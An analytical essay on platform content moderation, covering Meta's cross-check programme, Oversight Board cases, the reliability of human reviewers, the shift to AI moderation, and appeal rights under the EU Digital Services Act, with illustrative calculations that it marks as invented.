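A high overturn rate also doesn't show how important the posts are. Reviewers could overturn 90% of the decisions in a queue of party invitations marked as spam, and the public would gain very little.

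A low overturn rate is easier to interpret on the listed path. When reviewers overturned only 30% of decisions, they judged that the other 70% of posts had broken the rules, and most of those posts had been visible throughout the wait. The guarantee might still have been worthwhile if the wrongly flagged posts mattered enough, but that has to be weighed against the harm the violating posts did in the meantime.

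### One vote to keep a post up

After Meta flagged a post from a listed account, the company could remove it only if at least two further reviews went against the post. One review in its favour was enough to keep it up. The next table shows the effect of such a rule if each reviewer is right 80% of the time and reviewers make mistakes independently. The last row shows a majority vote for comparison.

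| | Permitted posts removed | Violations left up |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20% | 20% |
| Two reviewers, either can clear the post | 4% | 36% |
| Three reviewers, majority decides | 10% | 10% |

Meta told the Board that, for cross-checked posts, preventing wrongful removals generally mattered more than limiting views of violations, because of the "perception of censorship". That priority makes sense for a news report that Meta might wrongly remove, but much less sense for material that injures someone every time another person sees it.

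The Brazilian footballer Neymar's posts are the clearest example. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2021 that he had shared intimate images of another person without consent on Facebook and Instagram, where he had more than 100 million followers. According to the Guardian, the video stayed online for over a day, and an internal review found that people had viewed it 56 million times. Meta told the Board that a backlog had delayed its review of the posts.

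The rule was clear and hardly any context could have changed the answer, so removing the video at once was unlikely to be a mistake. Waiting did enormous harm to the person in the images. Hiding the video until someone had checked it would have done very little harm, even if Meta had turned out to be wrong.

The Board found it hard to understand how such a post could have waited if Meta had any system for putting urgent cases first. Facebook said the earlier version of cross-check removed high-severity violations immediately, but that did not happen here.

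Neymar also escaped the usual penalty of having his account disabled. Meta told the Board that it had only removed the content. Meta later announced a deal for him to stream games exclusively on Facebook. The Board couldn't establish whether other listed users got similar leniency, because Meta said it had no statistically significant data comparing their penalties with everyone else's.

### The newspaper post nobody reviewed

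Meta also has a channel, called High-Impact False Positive Override, that checks posts after it has removed them. Nobody can see the posts while they wait for review, so violations do no further harm, but the public can also lose access to permitted posts during that time.

The Oversight Board's *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022) describes how Meta's second-review system works. Software ranks removed posts by topic sensitivity, likelihood of wrongful removal, predicted reach and account sensitivity. Contracted reviewers then work through as many as they have time for. Meta can also restore a post automatically if it matches one that reviewers have already cleared.

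In January 2022 an Urdu-language newspaper based in Hyderabad, India, reported on its Facebook page that a Taliban spokesman had announced that schools and colleges for girls and women in Afghanistan would reopen in March. A user clicked to report the post but never finished the complaint. The click still triggered a classifier, which sent the post to an Urdu-speaking reviewer. The same day, the reviewer removed it as praise for a terrorist organisation.

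The newspaper appealed, and a second Urdu-speaking reviewer also ruled against it. Meta's rules allowed people to report on terrorist groups, but under its internal guidance, reviewers had to count as praise anything that "makes people think more positively about" such a group. The guidance did not define reporting. The Board thought the two reviewers had made an understandable mistake.

The post then joined the queue for high-impact wrongful removals, but no one reviewed it. Meta explained that other posts had higher priority scores and that it did not have enough reviewers. In mid-2022, fewer than 50 reviewers handled this queue in Urdu, a language with about 230 million speakers, and they also had other queues to handle. Meta restored the post on 25 February, 36 days after removing it, because the Board had chosen the case. By then, the page's administrator had served several days of restrictions.

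Meta didn't disclose which factor kept the score down. Predicted reach probably did not help, since the post had only about 300 views. The Board thought the subject and the newspaper's identity should have been enough to get the post reviewed. The newspaper's page had been in cross-check until Meta revised the system. The Board thought Meta probably would not have removed the post if the page had still been listed.

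More staff might not have corrected the mistake. A third reviewer working from the same guidance could easily have repeated it, because a bad instruction leads reviewers to make the same errors. The Board therefore asked Meta to narrow its definition of praise and clarify the exception for reporting, as well as to improve the ranking and add reviewers in every language.

### Five ways to measure public interest

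Cross-check mixed several ideas of which posts matter. They favour different people.

| Measure | Favours | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Large accounts and widely shared posts | Important reports that few people see |
| Fame | Celebrities and established public figures | Unknown witnesses |
| Topic | Anyone posting on a subject the software recognises | New events and languages the software handles badly |
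| Speaker's role | Officials, candidates and recognised journalists | Dissidents, freelancers and bystanders |
| Value to human rights | People documenting abuses and groups that often lose permitted posts | Posts whose value only someone with local knowledge can see |

**Reach** is attractive because a platform can predict it without judging the content. If Meta wrongly removes a post that a million people would have seen, it deprives more people than if only 300 would have seen it. But if the post does break a rule, the same million people see the violation while the post waits for review. High reach is therefore a good reason to decide quickly, but it does little to justify leaving a post up. Reach also understates the value of evidence, because footage of a war crime may need to reach only one investigator.

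Fame is a cruder measure of public interest because it applies to everything an account posts. The Board accepted that a large following can indicate public interest but said it should not by itself qualify an account for extra protection.

Ranking accounts by how much they spend does not measure public interest. In 2023, Meta introduced "guardrails" that sent content from advertisers spending more than $1,500 a day to human reviewers instead of letting software decide, according to Search Engine Land's *Meta gave special content moderation treatment to top advertisers*, which drew on documents obtained by the Financial Times. GRIP's *Meta defends using “guardrails” to protect its high spending advertisers* reports Meta's response that the practice was public knowledge, was meant to prevent incorrect flagging and did not give the biggest spenders free rein. A company may reasonably protect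 its revenue, but a wrongly blocked advert can do more damage to a corner shop than to a global brand.

Ranking by **topic** helps unknown people most, because a passer-by's video of a bombing counts as much as a broadcaster's. But topic alone doesn't separate that video from an armed group's propaganda about the same war, so the ranking also needs a good estimate of which posts the software has misjudged. The software also has to recognise the topic. The Board worried that Meta had devoted too few resources to training its systems on less widely spoken languages, which would leave posts in those languages lower in the queue.

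The argument for using the speaker's **role** is that voters need to hear what officials and candidates say, including things that count against them. But officials usually have other ways to reach the public, and a dissident may have none. Officials are also easy to find. Meta had a dedicated team to make sure that eligible government bodies were on the list, and says that if it included one national ministry, it would include all of that country's. It had no comprehensive way of identifying journalists or human rights defenders, and relied on staff with local knowledge to suggest them.

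Politicians also receive many of Meta's newsworthiness allowances, which let posts that break the rules stay up in the public interest. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) records 44 such decisions in the year to June 2025, 20 of them for politicians. This suggests that the speaker's role matters a good deal in practice, but it doesn't prove favouritism, because Meta doesn't report how many posts it considered and rejected.

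The Board preferred to measure a post's **value to human rights**, meaning what the post allows people to know or do, such as learn of an abuse, find medical advice or judge a government. This measure comes closest to what the public loses when a post is wrongly removed. However, someone usually has to read a post to assess its value, and the ranking is meant to determine which posts someone should read.

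A platform therefore needs substitutes that it can check in advance. The Board suggested starting with Meta's existing register of journalists and its trusted partners, the civil society groups that advise it. It also suggested that the ranker favour kinds of speech that Meta had often removed by mistake. Staff would still face politically charged choices, because both sides in a war will say that their footage documents the other's crimes. A published criterion covering all footage of attacks on civilians, regardless of who filmed it or who carried out the attack, would at least give outsiders a standard to hold the platform to.

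The Taliban case is a fair argument for keeping some kind of list. Guaranteed review for the newspaper's page would have covered the post even though the ranking software didn't rank it as important. But a list also protects whatever else the account posts, so it makes most sense where the software is weakest and the account has a record of following the rules.

### The case for equal treatment

Many people will think that a platform should not rank its users at all. Users all accept the same rules, and a removed post may mean a great deal to its author even if the public would never miss it. Any ranking gives a private company more influence over whose speech survives, and people with money and connections are most likely to benefit. Cross-check gives this objection a lot of support, because its listed users got more reviews, access to more exceptions and several days of visibility for posts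 that broke the rules.

Meta also told the public that the same policies applied to everyone. The Board called this misleading because only a small share of posts reached a reviewer who could apply all the policies.

But an equal number of reviews doesn't give people an equal chance of a correct decision. Suppose software wrongly removes 20% of the permitted posts from reporters who cover armed groups and 2% of everyone else's. If a second review corrects 85% of wrongful removals, reviewing the reporters' removed posts again reduces their error rate to 3%. This special attention means the platform treats them almost as well as other users. The same argument cannot justify extra reviews for a footballer whose posts the software judges as accurately as anyone's.

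Equal treatment also matters more at some stages than at others. Reviewing one removed post before another is a modest privilege when reviewers are scarce. Giving some users a looser rule, a lighter penalty or more time online for the same content is a much bigger privilege, and it isn't needed to prevent mistakes. Meta applied a looser rule in this way in October 2023, when it allowed hostage footage only from accounts in cross-check.

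The Board said that Meta should improve moderation for all its users, and that accurate decisions for everyone would remove the need for special programs based on identity. Until then, it was willing to let Meta prioritize some speech because of its importance.

### What the Board asked for and what Meta did

The Board made 32 recommendations. It said Meta should protect the accounts of journalists, human rights defenders, public officials and people whose posts it often removes by mistake, among others, and may protect some other accounts for business reasons. It also said accounts that repeatedly break the rules should not benefit from any system that delays enforcement. The Board wanted separate queues for the two protected groups, so that advertisers and celebrities would not compete with human rights cases for the same reviewers.

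Meta agreed to carry out 11 recommendations in full and 15 in part, said it would assess the feasibility of one, and declined five. It accepted that it should not run the system with a backlog or delay all action on potentially severe violations. It said that it already removed some extremely severe content while a review was pending, and that it would look at other options for the rest.

Meta promised to try to separate business from human rights but said that the line would sometimes be blurred. It is blurred for a large news publisher, which may be both an important partner and a source of public-interest reporting. This overlap is less persuasive as a reason for keeping the two in one queue, since Meta could have put accounts that qualified on both grounds in the human rights group.

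Meta refused to let users apply for a place on the list, arguing that bad actors would exploit the process and that too few applications would be useful. It also refused to label listed accounts publicly. The Board had argued that people should know when a politician or business partner had special protection, but Meta replied that a public label would attract hackers and encourage users to take advantage of the delay. The Board had considered the risk of hacking and thought that stronger account security could reduce it. Listed users would gain less from the delay if Meta hid serious violations during the review.

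The Board wanted Meta to use overturn rates to decide how quickly and how firmly to act while a post awaited review. For example, if reviewers almost never reversed a certain kind of decision, Meta could hide such posts sooner. Meta agreed to study the rates and look for reviews it could shorten. But it would not let past results affect a new decision, since that might presume guilt or treat people differently because of where they lived. This is a sound objection to using a country's average against an individual, but it is weaker when the overturn rate is for a specific rule and the only consequence is a short wait behind a warning screen.

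Meta also declined to report how many views violating posts received while they waited for review. Without that number, outsiders cannot weigh the benefit Meta claims for cross-check against the harm that the Neymar case exposed.

Meta's second-review system had clearly improved by mid-2023. The Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report* states that Meta had cleared the backlog for listed accounts. For 90% of the cases created in the first half of the year, resolution time was 96% lower than in the previous six months. At that rate, a case that once took five days would take about five hours. The figure leaves out the other 10% of cases, which may include the very long waits. It also doesn't show how Meta cleared the backlog. Meta had said it might let posts from listed accounts time out during surges, as ranked posts did, which would shorten the queue without anyone reviewing the posts.

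Separately from cross-check, Meta also used what it called technical corrections, which automatically blocked particular penalties for particular accounts, about 1,000 times a day in 2022. These were closer than cross-check to the exemptions described in the press. Meta gave the example of reputable publishers whose frequent posting looked like spam. After the Board's advice, Meta set criteria for technical corrections and cut the list by 55%.

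### Cross-check in 2025 and 2026

Meta's public description of cross-check, last updated in November 2024, still includes both paths. Users can now fill in a form to ask not to be on the list, but Meta will not tell them whether they were on it.

In March 2025 the teams that run the system asked the Board how they could cover more users. Turner (2025) writes in *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that this led to further investment in another system, Dynamic Multi Review, which sends a case back for more reviews until a majority agrees. It requires more reviewers for posts that are spreading widely or could do serious harm, and it doesn't depend on a list of privileged accounts. A majority vote also avoids cross-check's built-in bias, though it helps little when all the reviewers have the same bad instruction.

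It is hard to tell how much second review has achieved. Meta reported in August 2025 that it had cut weekly enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75% since it began its effort to reduce wrongful removals. But it had also raised the confidence threshold for automated removals, which would reduce wrongful removals even without second review. Meta acknowledged that its changes to reduce mistakes had also increased the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook.

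*H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) does not mention cross-check in its highlights of the following six months. Meta's attention had moved to AI. The company said in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* that people would concentrate on the most sensitive and difficult areas as more advanced models took over routine review.

The definition of "sensitive" therefore matters more than it did in 2022, when it determined only who got an extra review. Turner says Meta's most specialised reviewers will continue to handle activism, journalism and nuanced discussion. That is closer to the Board's idea of public interest than a score based on which executive might get a complaint. But a post like the Urdu newspaper's would benefit only if the software recognised it as journalism and Meta had a specialist who read Urdu and had time to review it.

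## Do human reviewers correct the machine's mistakes?

A human check improves moderation only if reviewers fix more harm than they cause. Cross-check's overturn rates can't show whether reviewers do this, because the rates include changes for the worse. To measure accuracy, researchers need a right answer that doesn't come from the reviewer. For a difficult post, the closest substitute is usually what several other people think, which is why much of the evidence is about agreement.

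### How often reviewers agree

Some of this evidence comes from Reddit, where volunteers moderate each community. Koshy, Choi and colleagues (*Venire*, 2024) knew of only two studies that had directly measured how often moderators disagree. In one, by Lucas and colleagues, two moderators who judged the same comment disagreed 23% of the time, across 222 comments. In the other, an earlier one led by Koshy, they disagreed on 13% of 134 comments, although the introduction to *Venire* gives the highest rate in that study as 16%. The new judgements also differed from the original moderation decisions 26% of the time in one study and 28% in the other.

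If every comment had one right answer, exactly one of the two moderators would be wrong whenever they disagreed. A disagreement rate of 23% would therefore mean that at least 11.5% of individual judgements were wrong, and a rate of 13% would mean at least 6.5%. The real figures would be higher, because two moderators who make the same mistake agree with each other.

The 77% agreement is also only moderately better than chance. Lucas and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.46, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Together, these figures imply that moderators who removed the same share of comments at random would have agreed about 57% of the time.

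These were volunteers judging discussion comments, and paid reviewers with a detailed rule about nudity may be much more consistent. Meta acknowledges in *Helping reviewers make the right calls* that two reviewers can reach different decisions when a policy isn't specific enough. It regularly audits a sample of decisions to find such gaps.

Reviewers are also poor at noticing which cases are hard. Koshy and colleagues paid 34 crowdworkers to apply a real rule against rudeness and hostility towards other users from r/ChangeMyView, a debate forum. For each of 200 test comments, the crowdworkers also predicted whether at least five of six other people would agree on the answer, and earned ten cents for each correct prediction. They were right 62% of the time. The published figures imply that predicting agreement every time would have been right about 61% of the time. The crowdworkers spotted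 only 40% of the comments that divided people. A platform that waits for reviewers to ask for help will probably miss many of the cases that need it.

### Time pressure, missing context and distress

The workload Meta reported in 2021 left each reviewer less than four minutes per post, assuming an eight-hour day with no breaks. In the post *Improving the accuracy of Community Standards enforcement by certainty estimation*, Facebook researchers Nguyen, Shi and colleagues (2020) name fatigue and pressure as common causes of simple mistakes, but don't measure how many mistakes result.

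Rushed review can still be the better use of time, depending on how much accuracy falls. In the earlier war footage example, a four-minute review was worth 1.9 a minute. Suppose managers cut the review to two minutes. If reviewers then corrected 60% of wrongful removals instead of 85%, and reversed 20% of correct removals instead of 10%, the value would rise to 2.2 a minute, because they would get through twice as many videos. If they corrected 50% and reversed 25%, it would fall to 1.5. A platform should test accuracy at different speeds before it sets a quota.

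More time doesn't help when the information a reviewer needs isn't on the screen. But people often disagree even when they have good context. Koshy and colleagues chose a rule because it needs little background, and they showed people the original post and the comment the user was answering. People still disagreed about roughly 39% of the test comments.

Distress is hard to study in a short experiment. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers who had just searched through abusive comments whether they felt stressed, discouraged or annoyed. The average answer was 1.9 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5. But they had chosen to do a single session with written comments, so their answers are weak evidence of how employees feel when they watch killings every working day.

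Facebook explained in its *Press Call Transcript* (2020) that reviewers couldn't handle the most graphic content from home, so it had begun bringing a small number back to the office during the pandemic. Neither source measures how many mistakes reviewers make because of distress. The harm to reviewers is reason enough to limit their exposure, regardless of its effect on their accuracy.

### Following the machine's lead

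A reviewer who sees the software's answer first may accept it without really checking. This means they reverse fewer correct decisions, but they also correct fewer wrong ones. Suppose a reviewer normally corrects 80% of wrongful removals and reverses 5% of correct removals. If they accept the software's answer unchecked in half of all cases, those rates fall to 40% and 2.5%, and the platform gets half the benefit from the same number of reviews.

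Lai and colleagues found signs of deference to a model in an experiment where people chose keywords to help software find abusive comments. Three groups saw the model's decisions on sample comments and a fourth did not. One common swear word was a poor choice for Reddit, where people often use it in friendly comments. It was not among the fourth group's ten most popular choices, but between 55% and 59% of people in each of the other groups chose it. One of those three groups also saw a list of the words the model relied on most, which included the swear word. As a set, that group's keywords were less precise than the fourth group's.

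Lai and colleagues also cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which people relied on a model more when the material was unlike its training data, even though the model was less accurate on that material. This is worrying because reviewers most need to overrule moderation software in such cases, for example when posts discuss a news event in a language it handles badly.

When Koshy and colleagues watched six moderators use a tool that showed a model's predictions, three said the predictions did not affect their removal decisions. Two made up their minds before looking. But one said that when they were unsure and the model seemed certain, they would probably follow the model. This is sensible if the model is usually right in such cases, but it leaves the platform with no independent check on them. One remark is weak evidence of how common the habit is. A platform could measure it by hiding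 the model's predictions from reviewers in a random sample of cases and comparing how often they disagree with the model when they can and can't see its prediction.

### When the reviewers went home

Large platforms suddenly lost much of their human review in the spring of 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Facebook sent its reviewers home in March and relied more heavily on technology, though many reviewers later resumed work from home (Rosen, 2020, *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*). YouTube also moved work from reviewers to software.

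YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes the choice this forced on the company. It could limit removals to what its remaining reviewers could handle, which would keep accuracy high but leave more violations up, or it could let software remove more videos without a human check and accept more wrongful removals. YouTube chose the second option. It accepted lower accuracy in violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled.

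The Jakarta Post's *YouTube video removals soar as software enforces rules* (2020) reports that YouTube removed just over 11.4 million videos from April to June, nearly double the previous quarter, though YouTube's own post says removals more than doubled. According to Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*, appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000, and videos reinstated on appeal rose from 41,000 to 161,000. The success rate therefore doubled, from 25% to 50%.

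Appeals grew roughly in line with removals, but users were twice as likely to win them as before. The simplest explanation is that more of the removals were wrong. It is unclear how much of this came from losing reviewers, because YouTube also began removing videos more broadly at the same time. It also did not issue strikes for most videos it removed without human review, which gave users with weak cases less reason to appeal, and it assigned extra staff to appeals.

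The reinstatements reveal only a small part of the mistaken removals, because users appealed fewer than 3% of all removals. If even 5% of the removals nobody appealed were also wrong, that would add about 550,000 videos to the 161,000 that YouTube restored.

YouTube's account of reviewers' work in normal times may be better evidence of what they had been doing. YouTube says that every quarter reviewers looked at millions of videos that software had flagged and decided they broke no rule. Some of those decisions were presumably mistakes, but it would be surprising if most were.

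Facebook's figures show the opposite problem, with less action against some harmful content. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) reports that the company acted on 1.7 million posts about suicide and self-injury in the first quarter of 2020 and 911,000 in the second. But it had acted on 5 million in the last quarter of 2019. Most of the first quarter came before reviewers went home, so that earlier, larger drop probably had another cause.

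Facebook's appeals can't show whether its removals became less accurate in the quarter when it was short of reviewers. Facebook's *CSER Data Snapshots* (2020) notes that the shortage limited its ability to offer appeals, so a low number of appeals doesn't indicate that the removals were accurate. Users could still say that they disagreed with a decision, and Facebook told reporters that its teams looked at these responses in bulk to find problems and restore posts.

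Julie Inman Grant, Australia's online safety commissioner, later told Axios that her agency saw a 600% increase in illegal and harmful content on Facebook and Instagram during the pandemic (*Facebook's content-review black hole*, 2023). People were spending more time online, so the missing reviewers can't account for the whole increase. Inman Grant also said the company had acknowledged at the time that its AI was still very imperfect and that people needed to stay involved.

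The software of 2020 was also much less capable than today's language models. The episode is good evidence that reviewers at the time did work the software could not, but it can't show how much a platform would lose by replacing them now.

### Letting people decide where the model acts alone

In conditional delegation, people decide in advance where the model is reliable enough to act without them, instead of checking its decisions one by one. The platform uses other methods everywhere else.

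Lai and colleagues tested the idea with keywords. A participant might choose the word "you", and the software would act on a comment only if it contained "you" and the model classified it as abusive. An ordinary keyword filter, such as Reddit's AutoModerator, acts on every comment that contains the word, so "you" would be a poor choice for it. With the model, "you" worked well on Wikipedia comments because the model was good at distinguishing attacks from ordinary uses of the word.

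The researchers recruited 240 crowdworkers and excluded six from the analysis for doing badly on simple trial questions. Half worked with 23,000 Wikipedia comments, which were similar to the model's training data, and the other half with 22,000 Reddit comments, which were unlike that data. Within each half, three groups saw the model's decisions, some with explanations, and a fourth wrote ordinary keyword filters. Everyone had to choose at least ten words and could earn a bonus for catching many abusive comments with few false alarms.

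On both sites, the chosen words made the software more precise than the model acting alone. Delegation also beat the keyword filters on Wikipedia, but it did no better than them on Reddit, where the model was too weak for people to find many words it handled well. Raising the threshold would not have solved this, since only 58% of the Reddit comments that the model scored above 0.93 were abusive.

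This method makes good use of scarce reviewers because a few choices can cover thousands of posts. But it leaves out abusive comments that contain none of the keywords, and the experiment did not measure how much abuse the participants missed. A large platform could delegate by rule, language or subject instead. For example, it might let a model act alone on English-language spam but require a person to review Arabic posts about armed groups.

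An earlier trial on a subreddit shows why people need to be able to set such limits. The researchers used a version of the model to report comments there without any conditions, and the moderators asked them to turn it off because it raised too many false alarms.

### When a second opinion helps

Asking several people to judge each post should reduce individual mistakes, but a platform can't have a panel review everything. Venire is a tool for Reddit moderators that suggests which cases need a panel. It learns from past decisions how each moderator tends to judge comments, then predicts how the whole team would judge a new one. If a moderator starts a panel, the majority decides.

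Koshy and colleagues simulated the method on part of a collection of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Five people had rated each comment for toxicity. The researchers used one randomly chosen rating as the first moderator's decision. To simulate a panel, they added a second rating and, if the first two differed, a third. They counted a decision as correct if it matched the majority of all five ratings.

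The best approach was to convene a panel when the first reviewer's decision conflicted with the majority decision the model predicted. Sending just over 30% of comments to panels this way worked nearly as well as sending all of them. For the 200 comments from r/ChangeMyView, the share needed was about 60%, perhaps because the model had far less data to learn from.

Sending the most controversial comments to panels did little to improve decisions. If five people split four to one, one of them chosen at random agrees with the majority 80% of the time, while a panel of three of them always does, because the other two outvote any dissenter. If they split three to two, one person agrees with the majority 60% of the time and a panel 70%. A panel therefore adds 20 percentage points when it corrects an unusual judgement, but only 10 when it settles a close dispute. Close disputes may still be worth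 discussing, since they can show moderators that a rule is unclear.

The simulation also counts every minority view as a mistake. That is reasonable if a team wants consistent decisions, but the majority can be wrong about slang that only one member understands.

Nguyen and colleagues describe a related system that Facebook built for its paid reviewers. It estimates each reviewer's accuracy from past decisions, combines their answers with the scores of Facebook's models, and asks for another review only when its confidence is too low. Suppose half the posts in a queue break a rule, and two reviewers disagree about one of them. The reviewer who says it breaks the rule is right 90% of the time, and the one who says it doesn't is right 60% of the time. A majority vote would need a third reviewer to break the tie, but taking the two reviewers' accuracy into account gives an 86% chance that the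 post breaks the rule, which may be high enough to skip the third review. In use at Facebook, the system needed up to 20% fewer reviews than majority voting.

Meta's Dynamic Multi Review sends a case back for review until a majority agrees. Suppose each reviewer is right 80% of the time, reviewers make mistakes independently, and the first two matching answers decide the case. Repeated review then cuts the error rate from 20% to about 10%, with an average of 2.3 reviews per post. The benefit is smaller if reviewers share mistakes. If half of their mistakes come from one unclear instruction that leads everyone to misjudge the same 10% of posts, repeated review leaves about 13% of decisions wrong, and extra votes cannot bring the error rate below 10%.

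### Language models take over the reviewing

In March 2026, Meta announced that more advanced AI systems would take on much of its review work over the next few years. It wants them to handle repetitive reviews of graphic content, as well as areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing their tactics. The company plans to rely less on outside firms for reviewers. People will still make the riskiest decisions, including reports to law enforcement.

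In some of Meta's early tests, AI caught abuse that even a more careful reviewer would have had difficulty catching. One system prevented an account takeover after it detected a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. Each of these would have looked harmless to a person. Another system stopped about 5,000 scam attempts a day that none of Meta's review teams had caught. Having a person check each of these decisions would probably add little.

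Meta says it compares each model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and puts a model in charge only after it has consistently beaten the existing methods in every test. How strict this is depends on how Meta divides the tests, because a model could pass a test that combined 50 languages while doing worse than people in ten of them.

The Financial Times reported in June that Meta aims to give language models 90% of its review work. This target applies only to certain types of content, according to heise online and The Decoder, though some headlines implied that Meta would replace 90% of its review staff. *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом*, in Ekonomichna Pravda, says people have generally handled users' appeals. The Financial Times' sources expected the change to save billions of dollars a year, but Meta denied that saving money was the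 aim.

Meta's main evidence is that its models make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. Suppose human reviewers correctly remove 900 violations and wrongly remove 100 permitted posts. If the percentages apply to those counts, the models would correctly remove 990 and wrongly remove 87, so precision would rise from 90% to about 92%. That would be a worthwhile gain at Meta's scale, but most of the wrongful removals would remain.

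The gain also seems to vary a lot between rules. Meta's system for adult sexual solicitation cut mistakes by more than 60%. If the average improvement is only 13%, some rules have probably seen much smaller gains, and the models may be worse than people on a few, although the two figures come from different tests.

Another problem is that Infobae found no explanation, in the accounts it consulted, of who decides what counts as a mistake. If Meta's experienced reviewers disagree with each other as often as Reddit's moderators do, a difference of 13% could depend partly on whose judgement is treated as correct.

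It is also unclear which model the figures describe, and a result for one model might not hold for another. According to The Decoder, Meta had been using Google's Gemini and told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Meta gave the same two percentages in June and in November, when it attributed them to its latest tests.

On 25 November, the Guardian published accounts from Meta employees who thought the change had gone badly. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that the company had cut some moderation teams by half or two-thirds. Harrison Dupré writes that one employee told the Guardian they had tried to contact certain teams about a problem and learned that those teams no longer existed. Infobae reports that the employees worried that each fault affects more users because AI works so much faster than a person.

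The employees can see individual failures that an average would hide, but they can't show how common those failures are. Outside counts have the same weakness. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025, according to Infobae. The monthly rate was almost five times as high. But the group counts only incidents it can document, and some of those may have been correct decisions. It may also have received more reports as it became better known.

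The Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad and colleagues, take a position between Meta and its critics. They expect the models to spare people from some of the worst material and to find violations on a scale that reviewers can't. They also warn that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and that safeguards must keep up with fast-moving crises. They ask for independent oversight of human decisions as well as automated ones, which seems right given how often people disagree.

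TikTok has also cut its EU moderators and automated most of its removals there, but those changes don't show whether its software is more accurate than its reviewers.

### A better average and the rare case

Even if Meta's 13% figure is exactly right, it doesn't show who should judge the rare posts where a mistake does great harm. The next table covers 10,000 posts, 200 of which are videos from a war. People make 500 mistakes and the model makes 435, which is 13% fewer. A mistake about a war video counts as 50 times as harmful as a mistake about an ordinary post. All the figures except the 13% are invented.

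| Who decides | Mistakes on 9,800 ordinary posts | Mistakes on 200 war videos | All mistakes | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 490 | 10 | 500 | 990 |
| The model | 375 | 60 | 435 | 3,375 |
| The model, with people for war videos | 375 | 10 | 385 | 875 |

The model makes fewer mistakes than people but does more than three times as much harm, because more of its mistakes involve war videos. This assumes that a mistake about a war video is 50 times as bad as an ordinary one, but the model would do more harm than people as long as it was at least 2.3 times as bad.

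Adding a human check to every decision could increase mistakes. If reviewers judge each post for themselves and have the final say, the model's answer no longer affects the outcome, and the result is the first row of the table. On ordinary posts, mistakes would rise from 375 with the model alone to 490.

If the reviewers often defer to the model, the outcome falls somewhere in between. For example, if they accepted half of its answers without really checking, they would make about 430 mistakes on ordinary posts and 35 on war videos, and the platform would lose much of the benefit of human judgement where it mattered most.

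The results for war videos could also be reversed. Reviewers who can't understand the caption, or who have a bad instruction, might misjudge 60 of the videos while a language model misjudges 10. Sending those videos to people would then do more harm than leaving them to the model. A platform has to compare people and models on each kind of case where mistakes do serious harm, using the reviewers who would do the work.

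It should do this before it lets the reviewers go. PPC Land's *Meta's secret weapon against content chaos* reports that expert reviewers, whose judgements help train Meta's models, need about two months of training to reach the required standard. If a platform discovered during a war that its model was misjudging footage of the fighting, new experts might not be ready until the worst was over.

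## Should everyone whose post is removed be able to reach a person?

A platform that leaves most decisions to software can still let anyone who objects reach a person. Users then choose which cases people review, and they seem to choose fairly well. EU users win about 30% of their appeals to platforms, and these appeals led to nearly 50 million reversals in two years (Pingen, 2026, *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*).

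Suppose the reviewers handling these complaints correct 80% of wrong decisions and reverse 5% of right ones, as in the earlier comparison of random and clustered removals. A 30% overturn rate would then mean that a third of the contested decisions were wrong. Reviewing 10,000 complaints would produce a net gain of about 2,300 correct decisions, compared with 265 for 10,000 removals picked at random. The comparison is rough because the 50 million may include reversals that software made without a reviewer.

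### What appeals miss

Users appeal only if they notice the decision, think they can win and have the time. When YouTube relied more on software in 2020, users appealed fewer than 3% of its removals. Users who do appeal may still not reach a person, as happened with the Al-Shifa hospital video.

People harmed by posts that stay up are even less likely to appeal. The legal scholar evelyn douek said in an interview on *The Sunday Show* (Hendrix, 2022) that in one quarter, the Oversight Board received 20 times as many appeals from people whose own posts Meta had removed as from people who wanted someone else's post taken down. As douek pointed out, this is no reason to think that Facebook's removals are 20 times less accurate than its decisions to leave posts up, since authors care more about their own posts than other people do.

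But the imbalance depends partly on who can complain and how. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers a year of disputes at an independent body that hears complaints from both individuals and organisations. Of the disputes the body could consider, 39% were requests to have a post removed, and only 16% were requests to have the complainant's own post restored. Organisations can complain on behalf of people who would not do it themselves, which may explain some of the difference.

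Appeals also come late. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to reach a decision. Even a decision made within a day can miss most of a post's audience. If a post gets half of its views in the first six hours and half of the remaining views in each six hours after that, it gets about 94% of them within a day. By then, most of the audience for a threat has seen it, and if software wrongly removed a news report at once, most of the people who would have read it that day have moved on.

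These view figures are invented. Some posts keep their value for much longer, such as footage of an attack that an investigator may need years later. A successful appeal can also cancel a strike or reopen an account, which helps the user from then on. Late review is therefore more useful for accounts and evidence than for comments on yesterday's news.

### What the law requires

Article 20 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires platforms to give users at least six months after each decision to complain through a free system. Users can challenge the removal or demotion of a post, the suspension of an account, or a refusal to act on something they reported. The platform must explain its answer and reverse any decision that the complaint shows to be unjustified.

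Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, and platforms may not rely "solely" on automation to make them. Software can therefore remove a post by itself, but a person must have some part in deciding the user's complaint. The law doesn't specify how much that person has to do.

On a strict reading, a person must take part in deciding every complaint. The ban applies to the decisions that platforms send to complainants, and a supervisor who never sees a case does not help decide it.

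The legal scholars Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman defend a looser reading in *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024). They argue that "supervision" lets qualified staff oversee the whole system without examining each complaint. They also cite recital 58, part of the law's explanatory introduction, which applies the phrase "subject to human review" to complaint systems rather than individual complaints.

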